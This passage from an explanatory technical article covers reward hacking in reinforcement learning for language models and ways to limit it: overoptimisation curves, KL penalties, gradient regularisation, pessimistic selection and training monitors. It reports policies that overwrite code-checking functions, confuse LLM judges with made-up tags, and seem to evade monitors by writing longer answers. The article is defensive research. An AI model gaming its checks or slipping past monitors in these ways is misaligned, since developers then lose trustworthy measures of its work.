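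But their measure of success is lenient. It counts any passage that outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document as a success, and some of their test queries have almost 100 relevant documents. On one dataset with such queries, documents scrambled with random noise "succeeded" for 73.5% of queries but reached the top ten for only 2.3%. Comparing success rates between attacks is more informative than the rates themselves.

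Learned writing habits can also transfer, as they did for one of Mordo and colleagues' agents. Taking the minimum of the encoders' scores can also discourage real improvements, because DocOpt's useful rewrites often scored lower with a second encoder.

A developer can also leave one encoder out of the reward and use it only for evaluation. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the policy may be exploiting something specific to the training encoders. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this kind of divergence between reward models trained on the same data. The held-out encoder should have different pretraining from the training encoders, and it stops being a useful check if the developer repeatedly selects models by its score. Real improvements can also make the two scores diverge, so a divergence is a reason to read the outputs.

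### The overoptimisation curve

A flawed reward can still be useful if training stops in time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label the training data for smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

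They plotted the score against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls back to its starting value at 55.

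*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work usually takes the reward model as given and doesn't examine how much divergence its training data can support.

The curve may be quite different for an encoder. In GRAPE, recall fell throughout training on the similarity reward, so the peak was at or near the start. Stopping early would only have limited the decline. The CLIP-trained captioner improved at retrieving images, but its grammar got worse, so the best stopping point depends on which quality the developer measures.

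### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that it didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so in their set-up it offered little benefit over stopping training earlier. Early stopping needs an independent measure to find where the gold score peaks, because the reward itself keeps rising.

A limit on KL divergence also restricts some exploits much more than others. If the only change to a policy is that it now always does something it previously did with probability $p$, the divergence is $-\log p$. Restating the question in every answer instead of in 10% of them gives a divergence of 2.3, while always writing one particular gibberish passage that initially had a probability of $10^{-39}$ gives 90. A limit of 7 would rule out the gibberish but still allow the policy to restate the question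 in every answer.

### Regularising the updates

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy would lose most of the gain. They therefore penalise steep gradients:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

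where $J$ is the average reward of a policy with weights $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows two of their experiments. In the first, a reward model scored answers to general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared the results with reference answers. In the second, a small language model judged answers to school maths problems, and a program checked the true accuracy.

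| Training | Preferred to reference answers | True maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The maths result is more convincing than the first experiment's, because GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preferences for the reward model in that experiment. In the judged maths runs without a limit, the smaller policy confused the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient grew as this began, so its size can also serve as a warning.

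Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a reward's errors if they form a broad plateau. Score inflation may be such a case, since many generic phrases raise similarity by about the same amount. Testing gradient regularisation on GRAPE's similarity reward would show whether it is.

Gradient regularisation failed in a later experiment. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a planted loophole. After two passes over the data, true reward had fallen to 0 with both ordinary training and gradient regularisation. Their own method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights change. It then removes the part of each reinforcement learning update that lies outside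 those directions. With this constraint, true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes.

However, ordinary training had reached 0.505 before it collapsed, and the constrained runs peaked between 0.52 and 0.54. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given most of the benefit. The constraint is more useful when nobody can see the peak, but it needs clean examples, and Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

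### Pessimistic selection

A system that samples many answers and returns the highest-scoring one can also exploit a reward, even without training. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce this by lowering the scores of unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features $T$ for ordinary answers. Its prediction $P$ tends to be poor for unusual ones, so the program selects the answer with the highest

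$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

On school maths problems, accuracy when selecting by reward alone peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of samples grew to 512. With the correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. BigBench-Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike the ones the small network had learned from. With 512 samples, accuracy there was 1.7% by reward alone and 11.0% with the correction. Choosing the most typical answer without using the reward gave 22.1%, so the reward model lowered accuracy on these tasks. A similar correction for an encoder would probably catch gibberish, but it might miss generic text, which is typical by nature.

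The studies above tested these limits on optimisation with reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges, but not with an embedding reward. The closest evidence for retrieval-based rewards comes from Lv and colleagues' poisoning policy, where a penalty for diverging from the reference model held back learning that the developers wanted.

### Monitoring a training run

All these limits work better if someone notices when exploitation starts. An independent measure is the most direct check, but it is often too slow to run at every step. Output statistics are faster to compute. Length, repetition and the share of identical outputs each revealed exploitation in runs described earlier, and Wen and colleagues' promotion gate relies partly on such statistics. For similarity rewards, developers could also track the average similarity between outputs and randomly chosen targets. If this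 average rises as fast as similarity to the right target, the policy is probably inflating its scores.

A monitor can also intervene during training. *Steering RL Training* compares penalising the outputs that a monitor flags with discarding them before the policy update. The test used programming problems with a loophole that let the model, Qwen3-4B, replace the function that checked its code. Without intervention, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps and eventually exploited it in 79% of test answers.

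With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced exploitation to about 0% and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. Discarding worked slightly less well because the model still earned reward for correct solutions that also replaced the checking function. It therefore kept replacing the function, and outright cheating slowly increased.

To simulate the mistakes real monitors make, the researchers flipped some of the perfect monitor's verdicts. They also tried a classifier that read the model's internal activations and a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Penalising flagged answers still prevented exploitation more often than discarding them, but it harmed programming ability slightly more, probably because the model learned to avoid harmless features of wrongly flagged answers. The judge was right only about half the time during training, though it caught 85–95% of the cheating. Penalising the answers it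 flagged still gave some protection, while discarding them failed in two of three runs.

A penalty fails if it is too small for the share of cheating that the monitor catches. If cheating earns a reward of 1, the monitor catches a share $c$ of it and the penalty is $P$, cheating earns $1 - cP$ on average. With a penalty of 1 and a monitor that catches 70%, cheating earns 0.3, so GRPO will still reinforce it if the problems are hard and the average reward is only 0.2. A penalty of 1.5 would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.05. Discarding flagged outputs fails when the monitor flags most of them, because few remain in each update and any cheating among them has a large effect.

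The policy may also learn to evade the monitor. In runs where the policy began exploiting the reward, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of these runs the answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to establish evasion, but once a monitor's output affects the reward, the policy can optimise against it as it can against any other part of the reward. The developer then needs another measure that is not used in training.

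Applying this to similarity rewards would be harder. A program can check whether code replaced the testing function, but it is often unclear whether wording suits a retriever or exploits it. A monitor could reliably flag copied questions but would make more mistakes with generic phrases or hedging, and the benchmark suggests that such mistakes reduce performance. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, penalties prevented exploitation in two runs and failed in the third.
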